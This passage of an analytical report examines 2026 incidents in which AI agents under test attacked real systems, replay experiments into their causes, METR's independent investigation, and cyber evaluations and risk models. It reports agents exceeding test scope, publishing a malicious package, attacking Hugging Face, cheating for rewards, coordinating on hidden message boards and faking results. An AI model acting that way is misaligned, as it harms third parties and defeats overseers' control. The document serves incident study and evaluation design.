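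Anyone counting incidents should check whether these disclosures overlap. Irregular mainly discusses the test with the matching name, whereas Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. The disclosures about the matching name may belong in one record, but the malicious PyPI package needs its own. The Washington Examiner mentions that Meta also reported a similar incident. Irregular doesn't name its customers, so we can't tell from its post whether Meta's case was a duplicate.

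A developer can also search its past runs for links to attacks that nobody has explained. In May 2026, attackers used thousands of accounts to publish tens of thousands of packages on RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby programming language, which had to suspend new registrations. *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*, an account by the security vendor Mend, does not attribute the attack to an AI model. Like the PyPI incident, it involved malicious packages in a public registry, but human criminals have done this for years, so it shouldn't count as a model-initiated incident. To rule out its own models, a developer could search its transcripts for the names of the accounts and packages.

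### One run in 23,500 and ten runs in 122

Anthropic's July figures give a rate of 6 in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 1 in 12. The two rates measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable, although AISI's is about 1,900 times as high.

Anthropic and AISI counted different events. Anthropic counted runs in which Claude got into a real organisation's systems. AISI counted anything an agent did beyond the scope of the test, and the most serious attempts failed. Many of AISI's cases would be near misses, which Anthropic's July figure leaves out. AISI's best-known number, 19, is a count of actions, and several of them came from the same run, so dividing it by 122 doesn't give the share of runs.

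The runs also differed. AISI gave every agent internet access and set a single difficult challenge. Anthropic's total covers many evaluations in which Claude could have obtained internet access, though in most of them it probably never did. Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the rate among runs with a working connection, but if, hypothetically, only 1,000 of the 141,006 runs had one, the rate among those would be 1 in 167.

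The results also depend on the mix of models tested. AISI tested seven, and 17 of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). The other two came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs (3%), and the other five models took none in 44 runs. These rates should be read with caution because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

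Finally, AISI could combine automated scans with expert reading of 122 runs, but Anthropic had to rely on an AI-driven search, which missed a case. Anthropic's incident rate also depends heavily on the choice of denominator. The four incidents involved seven runs, and dividing these by the 481 million transcripts in the wider search gives a rate of about 1 in 69 million. This is lower than Anthropic's July figure because the denominator is larger, not because Claude's behaviour improved. Irregular gives another rate, fewer than 1 in 10,000 "advanced simulations", which is compatible with Anthropic's July figure but covers several developers' models.

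To compare two models' propensity, an evaluator would have to give both the same task, instructions and access, and count the same events. The published rates are more useful for planning a search than for such comparisons. If 1 in 23,500 runs is harmful, someone who reads 1,000 transcripts at random has about a 4% chance of seeing a harmful one.

### Looking for causes

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the models' aims were acceptable and the test set-up was at fault. It said Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. Its evidence was that Claude repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its chain of thought. In its later assessment, Anthropic withdrew the claim and said it had inferred too much about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote.

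Experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript had changed the developer's view of the incident. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in about 1% of cases. The model could evidently recognise signs that the systems were real, but something about the situation made it explain them away.

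The researchers then edited what the model had just seen and restarted it from points partway through the transcript. When they restarted it just before it committed to publishing the package, stronger signs of a real network raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it carried on stayed at about 45%. Only a line stating that the target was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays. If the false belief that the target was simulated had been the main cause, weakening that belief should have made the model carry on less often.

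A reminder of which systems were in scope also helped, but its effect faded within a few turns. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since then. Clear instructions at the start of a test that runs for 10 hours or more may therefore become less effective as the test goes on.

These experiments have limits. Another AI model simulated the internet in the longer replays, AI graders judged most of the results, and the model started each replay with a record of its own earlier misbehaviour. Still, the experiments test a causal claim, which reading the transcript can't do. They also weakened the most reassuring finding from July, that the internal research model had stopped its attack when it realised the target was real. In most replays it carried on, so it may have stopped in the original incident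 by luck.

Anthropic's search of its training data found no single root cause. OpenAI reports four patterns behind its incident: cheating to obtain rewards, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. The tasks that agents discussed on the message board are evidence of the second pattern. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed. However, agents given these tasks probably also worked for longer, which gave them more time to find the board, so the effect of the tasks seeming impossible is hard to separate from the effect of time.

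AISI's runs suggest that agents may break the rules even when a task can be solved within them. Some prompts wrongly led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but agents also broke the rules when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors, including disabled safeguards and the lack of any explicit rule about what agents could do online.

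Irregular argues that its incident reveals nothing notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour, because the real domain was so poorly secured that most frontier models could have broken in. This is a good argument about capability, but it doesn't settle whether the models differ in propensity, since their instructions pointed to a target inside the simulation and only a few of them targeted the real domain.

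The choice between these explanations affects what a developer fixes. An operational failure calls for better network controls and checks on contractors. Misalignment calls for changes in training, because a different failure of containment could lead to the same behaviour. Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI all made changes to their test environments, and both companies are also changing how they train their models. (The pauses and restrictions that followed are a matter for release and safeguard decisions.)

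### METR's case for independent investigation

METR published its proposal, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposes that AI companies should log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading those investigations or at least reviewing them closely.

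A log is useful because investigators can't tell from one incident whether a behaviour is common. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents at major developers acted against their users' intentions, for instance by escaping from a test environment or faking results. Many of these would look like oddities if considered one at a time. A log would also let investigators check whether a behaviour had appeared in milder forms before it did any damage.

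METR wants an investigation to establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed, whether they deceived anyone and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also wants the investigation to trace the behaviour to its origins in training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without some of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower inquiries to establish the basic facts sooner.

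Developers have reasonable objections to this. Outsiders with that much access could leak trade secrets or, worse, the model itself. Staff may also speak less freely, and a company that expects a damaging report may not invite outsiders at all. But Anthropic discovered its fourth incident because it was preparing records for outsiders, and closer study found faults in both companies' first accounts.

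### The dispute over METR's access to OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research had much less access at OpenAI than METR's proposal calls for. Anthropic has since promised METR more.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site, over three visits | Eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, nearly all from 7–13 July | Wide access, including transcripts from outside the incident dates |
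| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main attacker | Access to the relevant models, under the plan announced in July |

The investigation at OpenAI covered seven agreed questions about the models, their instructions and what the agents did and why. OpenAI added the seventh question, whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, or the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. It also excluded the message boards that agents had used since May and the attack on OpenAI's infrastructure that continued until 19 July.

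OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private version contained more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed METR to quote only 30 of them in the public version, and METR had to paraphrase some of the rest.

Critics objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. They wanted something more like the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigations of plane crashes, in which the board has full access and controls its own report. Some argued that if companies wouldn't agree to this, the law should require it after serious incidents.

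OpenAI gave reasons for several of the limits. It chose 26 June as the official start of the period because a model first gained administrator access to a key internal system that day, and 13 July as the end because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. METR's transcripts support the second date. OpenAI said that it had restricted the main model for safety and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The original plan gave METR two days on site, but OpenAI twice invited the investigators back to look at more data.

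METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, which it needed to analyse transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens. It says that OpenAI was forthcoming and removed nothing important to its conclusions other than what the report notes. METR defends the arrangement and stands by its findings, but it admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its editing decisions.

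The investigation was narrow, as critics said. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it, so its work can't be used to verify OpenAI's account of how it detected and handled the incident. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) also notes that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents. This is a significant gap, given how much a reminder about scope changed Claude's behaviour.

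The complaint is weaker when it is about what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. METR had transcripts for most of the activity on the main board, checked how complete they were, and published findings that OpenAI probably didn't welcome. The larger problem there was the volume of material. METR relied on AI agents to read most of it, and expects that they made errors it didn't catch.

The most important limit on METR's investigation was probably that it couldn't restart the model that led the attack on Hugging Face at chosen moments and change its inputs. As a result, its account of why the agents acted relies heavily on what they wrote. Anthropic's researchers could run such tests on the model they investigated, which is partly why Anthropic gave up its July explanation. The limit on METR was also the easiest to justify, since restricting access to a dangerous model is sensible, but a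 developer could still let investigators run the model on an isolated machine, under supervision, once the emergency is over.

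## Turning incidents into pre-deployment tests

A developer can use past incidents to choose what to test before it releases its next model. It can look for patterns that recur across many incidents, work out which parts of each pattern are hardest for attackers, and build tasks that represent those parts. It can't replay the attacks themselves, because it has no copy of the victims' networks and public accounts leave out most of the detail. Even a perfect replay would mainly show how the model performs on one network.

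### Google DeepMind's method

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) starts with more than 12,000 instances, catalogued by Google's threat intelligence team, in which attackers from over 20 countries tried to use AI. These instances are much smaller than incidents. Typical ones were looking up a published software flaw, making a scam email more persuasive, or adding an encryption function to existing code.

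Such requests show where attackers want help, but not what a whole attack takes. To find out, the researchers used a public list of major cyberattacks and detailed breach reconstructions from Mandiant, Google's incident response business. They selected types of attack by how common they are, how much damage they can do and how much AI is likely to help, which left seven "attack chains".

| Attack chain | What the attacker does | Past example |
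|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Tricks people into giving access | Democratic National Committee email leak, 2016 |
| Malware | Installs harmful software | NotPetya, 2017 |
| Denial of service | Floods a service with traffic | Attack on Dyn, 2016 |
| Man in the middle | Intercepts or alters communications | Superfish adware, 2015 |
| SQL injection | Slips database commands into a website's input fields | TalkTalk breach, 2015 |
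| Zero-day attack | Exploits a flaw the software's makers don't know about | Stuxnet, 2010 |
| Cross-site scripting | Plants code that runs in other visitors' browsers | Attacks on Roundcube webmail, 2024 |

The seven attack chains overlap. For example, a phishing email can deliver malware that exploits a zero-day flaw. SQL injection and cross-site scripting are closer to types of flaw than to whole attacks. The list also omits attacks through a supplier, such as the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign, although the researchers used SolarWinds as a case study in the next step.

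### Finding the costly stages

The researchers analysed each chain for bottlenecks. They divided attacks into the seven stages of an older scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin, in which "weaponization" means preparing the malware or exploit. They drew a first list of likely bottlenecks from Mandiant's data.

They then checked the list by surveying ten of Google's offensive security experts. For each stage of 13 very damaging attacks, all from 2010 or later, the experts estimated ranges for the days of effort and the money needed to repeat it, assuming that a median Google security expert did the work without AI. For seven of the attacks, two experts made independent estimates and could revise them after seeing each other's reasoning. For the other six, one expert made the estimates and a second commented. The researchers converted days into dollars using a salary of $500,000 and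 defined a bottleneck as any stage that made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives (theft, damage) | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
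| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

The shares probably cover all 13 attacks, including those in which the stage was not a bottleneck, since four of the seven shares are below the 10% cut-off and all seven add up to about 100%. A single attack can change the dollar averages a lot. Without SolarWinds, the average cost of actions on objectives drops from $525,000 to $16,500, and the stage's share drops from 17.6% to 11%.

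The choice of expert is a bigger problem. A median security expert at Google is much more skilled than most criminals, so a stage that takes the expert two days may stop a small gang completely. Estimates in days of effort don't show this difference. A developer whose harm scenarios include unskilled attackers would need to repeat the analysis for them, and would probably find different bottlenecks.

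The choice of scheme matters too. Lockheed Martin's seven-stage scheme has no separate stage for lateral movement, and the researchers put one of the main lateral movement techniques, exploiting remote services, under installation, the cheapest stage in the survey. A team that relied only on the seven stages could easily give lateral movement too few tests, even though it was the best marker of a high-risk attacker in Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts.

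### The fifty challenges

Next, the researchers chose 50 capture-the-flag challenges that tested skills relevant to the bottlenecks. The challenges came from the private library of a company called Pattern Labs, so the answers were unlikely to be in the training data of the model they tested, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model could run up to 30 commands on each challenge and solved 11: both of the trivial ones, four of eight easy ones, four of 28 medium ones and one of 12 hard ones. It often mistyped commands, fell back on generic strategies or kept trying small variations of something that had already failed.

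These scores are out of date, because far stronger models have replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the pattern is still instructive. The model succeeded 40% of the time at operational security, such as avoiding detection, 30% at malware development, 11% at gathering information and 6% at exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues link its best skills mainly to installation and command and control. According to their survey, those two stages together account for under 10% of an average attack's cost, so an AI that eliminated the cost of both would save an attacker less than one that halved the cost of weaponization (about 18%).

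That comparison somewhat understates the importance of evasion, because an intruder who gets caught may lose everything spent on the earlier stages, a loss that cost shares don't capture. The researchers thought other evaluations neglected evasion and persistence, and they were probably right.

The method was supposed to produce a "cost differential score", an estimate of how much cheaper a model makes attacks. The researchers instead published success rates and a heat map of possible savings. Converting a success rate into a saving requires knowing how long a person takes to do the same task, which a capture-the-flag score doesn't include.

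### From one incident pattern to one test

The exploit_agent system turned newly released patches into exploits. Weaponization is the stage of this pattern that would otherwise take a specialist's time.

To represent that stage, evaluators could collect 40 security patches released after the model's training data ends. For each patch, they would give the model the old code, the new code and an isolated, running copy of the old version. They would also include ten patches that fix no security flaw, to check whether the model falsely reports success.

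An exploit should count as a success only if it works. Most of the supposed exploits for the PHP flaws in October 2026 didn't, and a grader who only read the code might have passed many of them. To test whether an exploit works, the evaluators hide a random string where only someone who had exploited the flaw could read it, and a program checks whether the model has retrieved it. The exploit must then work again on a fresh copy of the target, because attackers need something they can reuse.

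The main human baseline is the time specialists take with the same files and tools but no AI. To measure a gain in skill, evaluators would also need to test ordinary programmers, half with the model and half without it. A developer should run the same test on the next best model available to attackers.

Suppose that specialists take five days on average. At Google's salary figure, spread over 250 working days a year, that costs $10,000. The model's attempts cost $200 each and one in four works, so a working exploit costs $800 on average, provided that failures are easy to spot. The stage is now 92% cheaper. If it used to account for 36% of the cost of an attack, the whole attack is about 33% cheaper. (All these figures are invented except the salary and the 36%.)

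The time saved might matter more than the cost saved. If the exploit is ready within hours of the patch, many organisations won't have installed the patch yet, and a test that measured only cost would miss this. The test also covers only weaponization, so a high score doesn't show that the model can run the whole campaign.

### Weighting by frequency or by harm

A suite with many tests needs a way to combine their results. Rodriguez and colleagues weighted techniques by how often attackers used them in real cases. The alternative, weighting them by how much harm they cause, can give the opposite answer.

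In the 832-account study, 67.3% of accounts sought help with malware and 6.5% with lateral movement. If a test suite covered only these two activities and weighted them by frequency, malware development would make up 91% of the score and lateral movement 9%. An evaluator who weighted them by harm might give malware development 30% and lateral movement 70%. The table compares two hypothetical models.

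| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Malware tasks solved | 80% | 60% |
| Lateral movement tasks solved | 20% | 70% |
| Total, weighted by frequency | 75% | 61% |
| Total, weighted by harm | 38% | 67% |

Model A looks more dangerous when tests are weighted by frequency, and Model B when they are weighted by harm. Frequency weights at least come from counts, although those counts reflect all the biases in how incidents are detected. A bigger problem is that a technique may be rare because earlier models were bad at it. If a new model becomes good at it, a frequency-weighted suite would give that new ability the least weight.

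Harm weights avoid that but depend heavily on judgement. A few disasters can also dominate them, as SolarWinds dominated the survey's average for actions on objectives.

Neither kind of average accounts for the sequence of stages in an attack. A model that solves every malware task but no lateral movement task can't spread through a network on its own, however high its total score. It is therefore better to publish results for each stage. Frequency is a reasonable guide to which requests will reach a developer's filters most often, and harm is a reasonable guide to which results should worry the developer most. To find out whether a model can link the stages, evaluators need a test that contains all of them.

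### AgentCyberRange

In June 2026, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai released an open benchmark for this purpose. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) divides an attack into breaking in through a website and spreading through the network behind it, and tests each part separately.

The first part uses 15 real web applications with 110 flaws. Of these flaws, 56 were public, 18 were zero-days, and the researchers planted the other 36 deep in the applications to test how well the AI explores. The second part has eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, of which 113 are decoys that lead nowhere. Some networks run antivirus software or restart their machines from time to time, and a few have an AI defender that reacts to suspicious activity.

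An AI system gets credit only for effects that a program can verify. To get credit for exploiting a database flaw, it must use that specific flaw to read a random string from the database. To get credit for taking over a machine, it must leave a marker file there.

The best of the six systems was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in Codex, the company's coding agent. On average over three attempts, it exploited 16.1% of the web flaws and completed 31.7% of the network tasks. The other five exploited 3–15% of the flaws and completed 6–15% of the tasks. More concrete hints raised GPT-5.5's results to 33.0% and 46.3%, so finding the way in was a large part of the difficulty. It found 35% of the flaws two steps into an application but only 11% of those six steps in.

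Results varied a lot between attempts. GPT-5.5's scores rise to 28.2% and 43.9% if a task counts as solved when any of the three attempts solved it. These scores are more relevant for an attacker who can keep trying, but failures in a real network can alert the defenders, and the AI systems repeatedly set off traps and left warnings in the logs. They also wasted time on machines with no weakness. In one network, they broke into a company wiki but failed to search it properly for the passwords that would have let them go further into the network.

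A test's rules can make a score too low. Liu and colleagues checked results against a list of known flaws, but GPT-5.5 also found a zero-day that wasn't on the list, in the popular AI program ComfyUI. They also stopped each attempt after two hours. They excluded 12 attempts in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue, which makes sense for measuring ability, but an estimate of what the public can do with the model should count refusals as results.

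They argue that developers should run complete attack workflows like these before releasing a model. The scores are more dated than the argument, because developers had replaced most of the tested models by the end of the year.

### Zero Energy

The Last Ones, one of AISI's earlier cyber ranges, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in two of ten attempts, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

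AISI then built Zero Energy, a much harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) explains that the new range has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The range took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate groups of accounts and machines, for corporate work, management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software runs on the machines. The model starts with a connection to the network but no account on it. It has to gain control of the research group's Windows systems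 and prove it by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AgentCyberRange's two-hour limit would have cut off all of the model's successful runs, so a developer that tests with short time limits may conclude that a model can't complete a task when it only needs more time.

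The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this in its ranges before. As recently as February, Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) found that models often solved a challenge on the first try or not at all, because they couldn't correct their own errors.

The most important limitation is that no person or AI responded to alerts, although the security software still worked automatically. A competent security team might stop an intruder who needs 15 hours before they finish. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections for stored passwords, and the machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into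 the outer machines, so the results don't establish that the models could have completed that first stage as AISI had designed it, though real networks contain such mistakes too.

Other factors make the results an underestimate. Zorz notes that better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human partner could all have improved them, and that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

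GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs on this network. If the runs were independent, its true success rate there is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. The results are much weaker evidence about other well-defended networks, because AISI tested only one. Even so, according to Constantin, AISI sees the results as backing OpenAI's judgement that the two models have reached the "Critical" level.

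Coded incidents can also reveal gaps in realistic tests like these. In the 2025 GTG-1002 campaign, Claude used stolen credentials to move through a victim's cloud systems. Neither test covers this route, because Zero Energy has no cloud services and AgentCyberRange doesn't test the abuse of cloud permissions.

### Why incidents trail behind capability

Incidents show the minimum a new model can do, provided it is at least as capable as the models attackers used. It may be able to do more, partly because many attackers don't use the best models. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributes much of the fall in attackers' costs to hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the frontier, though the gap has since narrowed.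 Anthropic took about two months to publish GTG-1002 after noticing it, and Zero Energy took five months to build. With delays of six, two and five months, a test based on an incident would target what the best models could do 13 months earlier. By comparison, only eight months passed between AISI's report of the first success on a weakly defended range and its report of success in every completed run on a hardened one.

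Official warnings show the same delay. In September 2026, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British agency issued that warning on 3 November, while experts still saw no matching increase in exploitation. Three weeks later, the agency said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. One statement concerns attacks in general and another only AI-assisted attacks, so they aren't quite comparable. Still, a developer would have been wrong to be reassured by the lack of a visible rise in September.

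Attackers and models also tend to stop at the first method that works. When models from four companies reached real systems during tests in the summer of 2026, most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Those cases provide almost no evidence of an upper limit on what the models could have done against a better defended target.

A minimum is still useful for checking the tests. If a new model fails a task that an older one completed in a real intrusion, evaluators should first suspect the test. The model may have had poor tools or too few steps, or it may have refused. Evaluators should conclude that the new model is weaker only after ruling these out.

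Forward-looking tests have to sit beside the incident-based ones. These start from what a model might do next and include tasks that no model has yet solved. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes one, FrontierCyber, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither solved any in the top category, "Elite". (Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels may not match what models find difficult.)

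On Zero Energy, the same two models scored 0% and 100%. FrontierCyber is more useful for measuring the change because its tasks vary in difficulty and models still can't complete some of them. A range that every new model beats can no longer measure progress, but AISI plans to use Zero Energy to compare other companies' models.

A developer needs incident-based tests to learn whether a model would help today's attackers, and forward-looking tests with unsolved tasks to notice when it can do something none of them has done yet. The incident-based tests probably cover most of the present harm, since the British agency said in November that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting with AI frameworks were new. Some of the effort spent on forward-looking tests will go to attacks nobody attempts, but the developer still needs them because people will use the model for months or years after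 release.

Realistic tests of either kind also need careful isolation. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models went beyond the intended boundaries of outside evaluators' tests.

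## Turning incidents into risk estimates

A test can show that a model turns patches into working exploits. How much damage follows depends on how many attackers use the model, how often they try, how often they get in and what each break-in costs the victim. A simple formula combines these factors:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

"Expected" means the average over many possible years, so the loss in any one year could be much higher or lower. All the figures in this example are invented.

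| | Attackers | Attempts each per year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 4 | 5% | $1 million | $20 million |
| With AI | 150 | 6 | 8% | $1 million | $72 million |

AI raises the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker by half each, and the chance of success by 60%. None of these changes is dramatic, but together they multiply the loss by 3.6.

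Errors multiply too. If each of the four factors could be double or half its true value, the true figure with AI could be anywhere from $4.5 million to about $1.2 billion. Independent errors would partly cancel out, making the extremes unlikely. But someone who underestimates an AI model will probably underestimate its effect on several factors at once. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop with 22 experts, that most current risk models assume independence and that this is rarely justified.

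Different kinds of incident source inform different factors.

| Source | Factors it can inform | What an analyst can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' records | Attackers, attempts per attacker | How many accounts belong to one group, and how many targets it worked on |
| Security firms' investigations | Chance of success, loss per success | The stages at which intruders got through or got stuck, and the cost of recovery |
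| Victims and national agencies | Chance of success, loss per success | Failed and successful attempts on similar organisations, and reported costs |
| News databases and ledgers | None separately | New kinds of attack to model, and a rough trend in known attacks |

A complete count of successful attacks would equal the product of the first three factors, so an analyst could multiply that count by the average loss. Separating the factors is useful because AI, or a safeguard, may change one without changing the others.

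The formula doesn't fit model-initiated incidents, which have no attacker. For those, an analyst can multiply the number of runs by the chance that a run ends in an intrusion and by the loss per intrusion. At the rate Anthropic reported in July 2026, about 1 in 23,500, about 43 of a million similar runs would end in an intrusion. That rate would apply only to the same models and test set-ups, and Anthropic has since changed its set-ups.

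### Nine modelled attacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used the four factors to estimate how AI changes the yearly loss from nine kinds of attack. They chose the attacks with help from four security experts, favouring those that were common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI. They graded attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the most capable states).

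| Attacker | Attack | Modelled loss with the best AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and fake business emails | Higher (largest rise) |
| OC2 | Data theft and extortion using bought passwords | Higher |
| OC2 | Stealing login details to sell to other criminals | Higher |
| OC3 | Flooding a service with traffic | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a small company | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
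| OC4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure facility | Higher |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure facility | Higher |
| OC5 | Espionage with malware that keeps changing its form | Lower |

The risk estimate for each attack began with a baseline, meaning the loss when attackers get negligible help from AI. The baselines used figures from agencies, police, security firms and the specialist press, mostly from the previous two or three years, and one expert reviewed each baseline. An attack's chance of success was the product of the chances of completing each tactic it needs from MITRE's catalogue. Small gains at each stage can therefore raise the overall chance considerably. If an attack needs five tactics, it succeeds 33% of the time when each has an 80% chance, and 59% of the time when each has a 90% chance.

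The next step was to estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI of a given ability. The researchers measured ability with two benchmarks, Cybench, which has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from bug bounty programmes. They approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to make estimates for ransomware against small companies. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay within that range. The experts then discussed their disagreements and estimated again. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability, each expert made about 50 of these estimates per round.

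Repeating this for every attack would have taken too long, so for the other eight the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five security specialists with different backgrounds. A human expert looked for implausible answers. Finally, a program drew random values from the ranges many times to produce a spread of possible losses for each attack.

The modelled loss rose for seven of the nine attacks, and was significantly higher still for an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single factor explained the rise across all nine attacks. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts expected that more attempts would attract the police.

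The two falls are probably at least partly artefacts. The simulated experts said that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. If a baseline includes a small chance of a very large loss, replacing it with a narrow range lowers the average even when the best guess hardly changes. Real events also count against the espionage result. Anthropic had noticed the GTG-1002 group using Claude for espionage in September 2025, and a state-sponsored group would be unlikely to give an AI most of the work if it only got in the way. (GTG-1002 may not have been an OC5 operation, so the comparison is loose.)

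The phishing result has a different weakness. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, so the estimators had to guess how well a model deceives people from how well it solves hacking puzzles.

Murray and colleagues could compare human and simulated experts only on ransomware against small companies. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiplied, the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. If the simulated experts were equally cautious about the other eight attacks, the results for those attacks are too low. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI, which makes little sense when the stronger AI can do everything the weaker one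 can. The human estimates had flaws too. One expert put a factor's value with AI at a third of its value without AI.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes checks on the simulated experts, such as whether their estimates changed sensibly when the researchers varied the attacker's skill or the target's defences. A simulated expert can pass such a check and still give estimates that are wrong by a factor of ten.

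Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They did not model defenders who respond with AI, and they assumed that attackers could get around every safeguard. They also treated each tactic as a complete success or a complete failure. The nine attacks they modeled don't cover all cyber risk worldwide. Models have also improved so much since the October 2025 results that the estimates for an AI that solves both benchmarks probably fit the present better than those in the table.

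### A Bayesian network for phishing

Murray and colleagues stored their estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities. Each node is a variable, such as the quality of AI-written emails, with a probability for each possible state. An arrow from one node to another means that the first influences the second. When new evidence changes one node, a program recalculates the others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks to judge how close a model is to an intolerable level of risk.

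Their example for phishing connects AI's command of language and the quality of email filters, among other things, to whether an employee opens a malicious email. A smaller network with invented numbers is enough to show the arithmetic:

- 60% of phishing emails are convincing and 40% are clumsy.
- Filters stop 70% of the convincing emails and 90% of the clumsy ones.
- Employees open 20% of the convincing emails that reach them and 5% of the clumsy ones.

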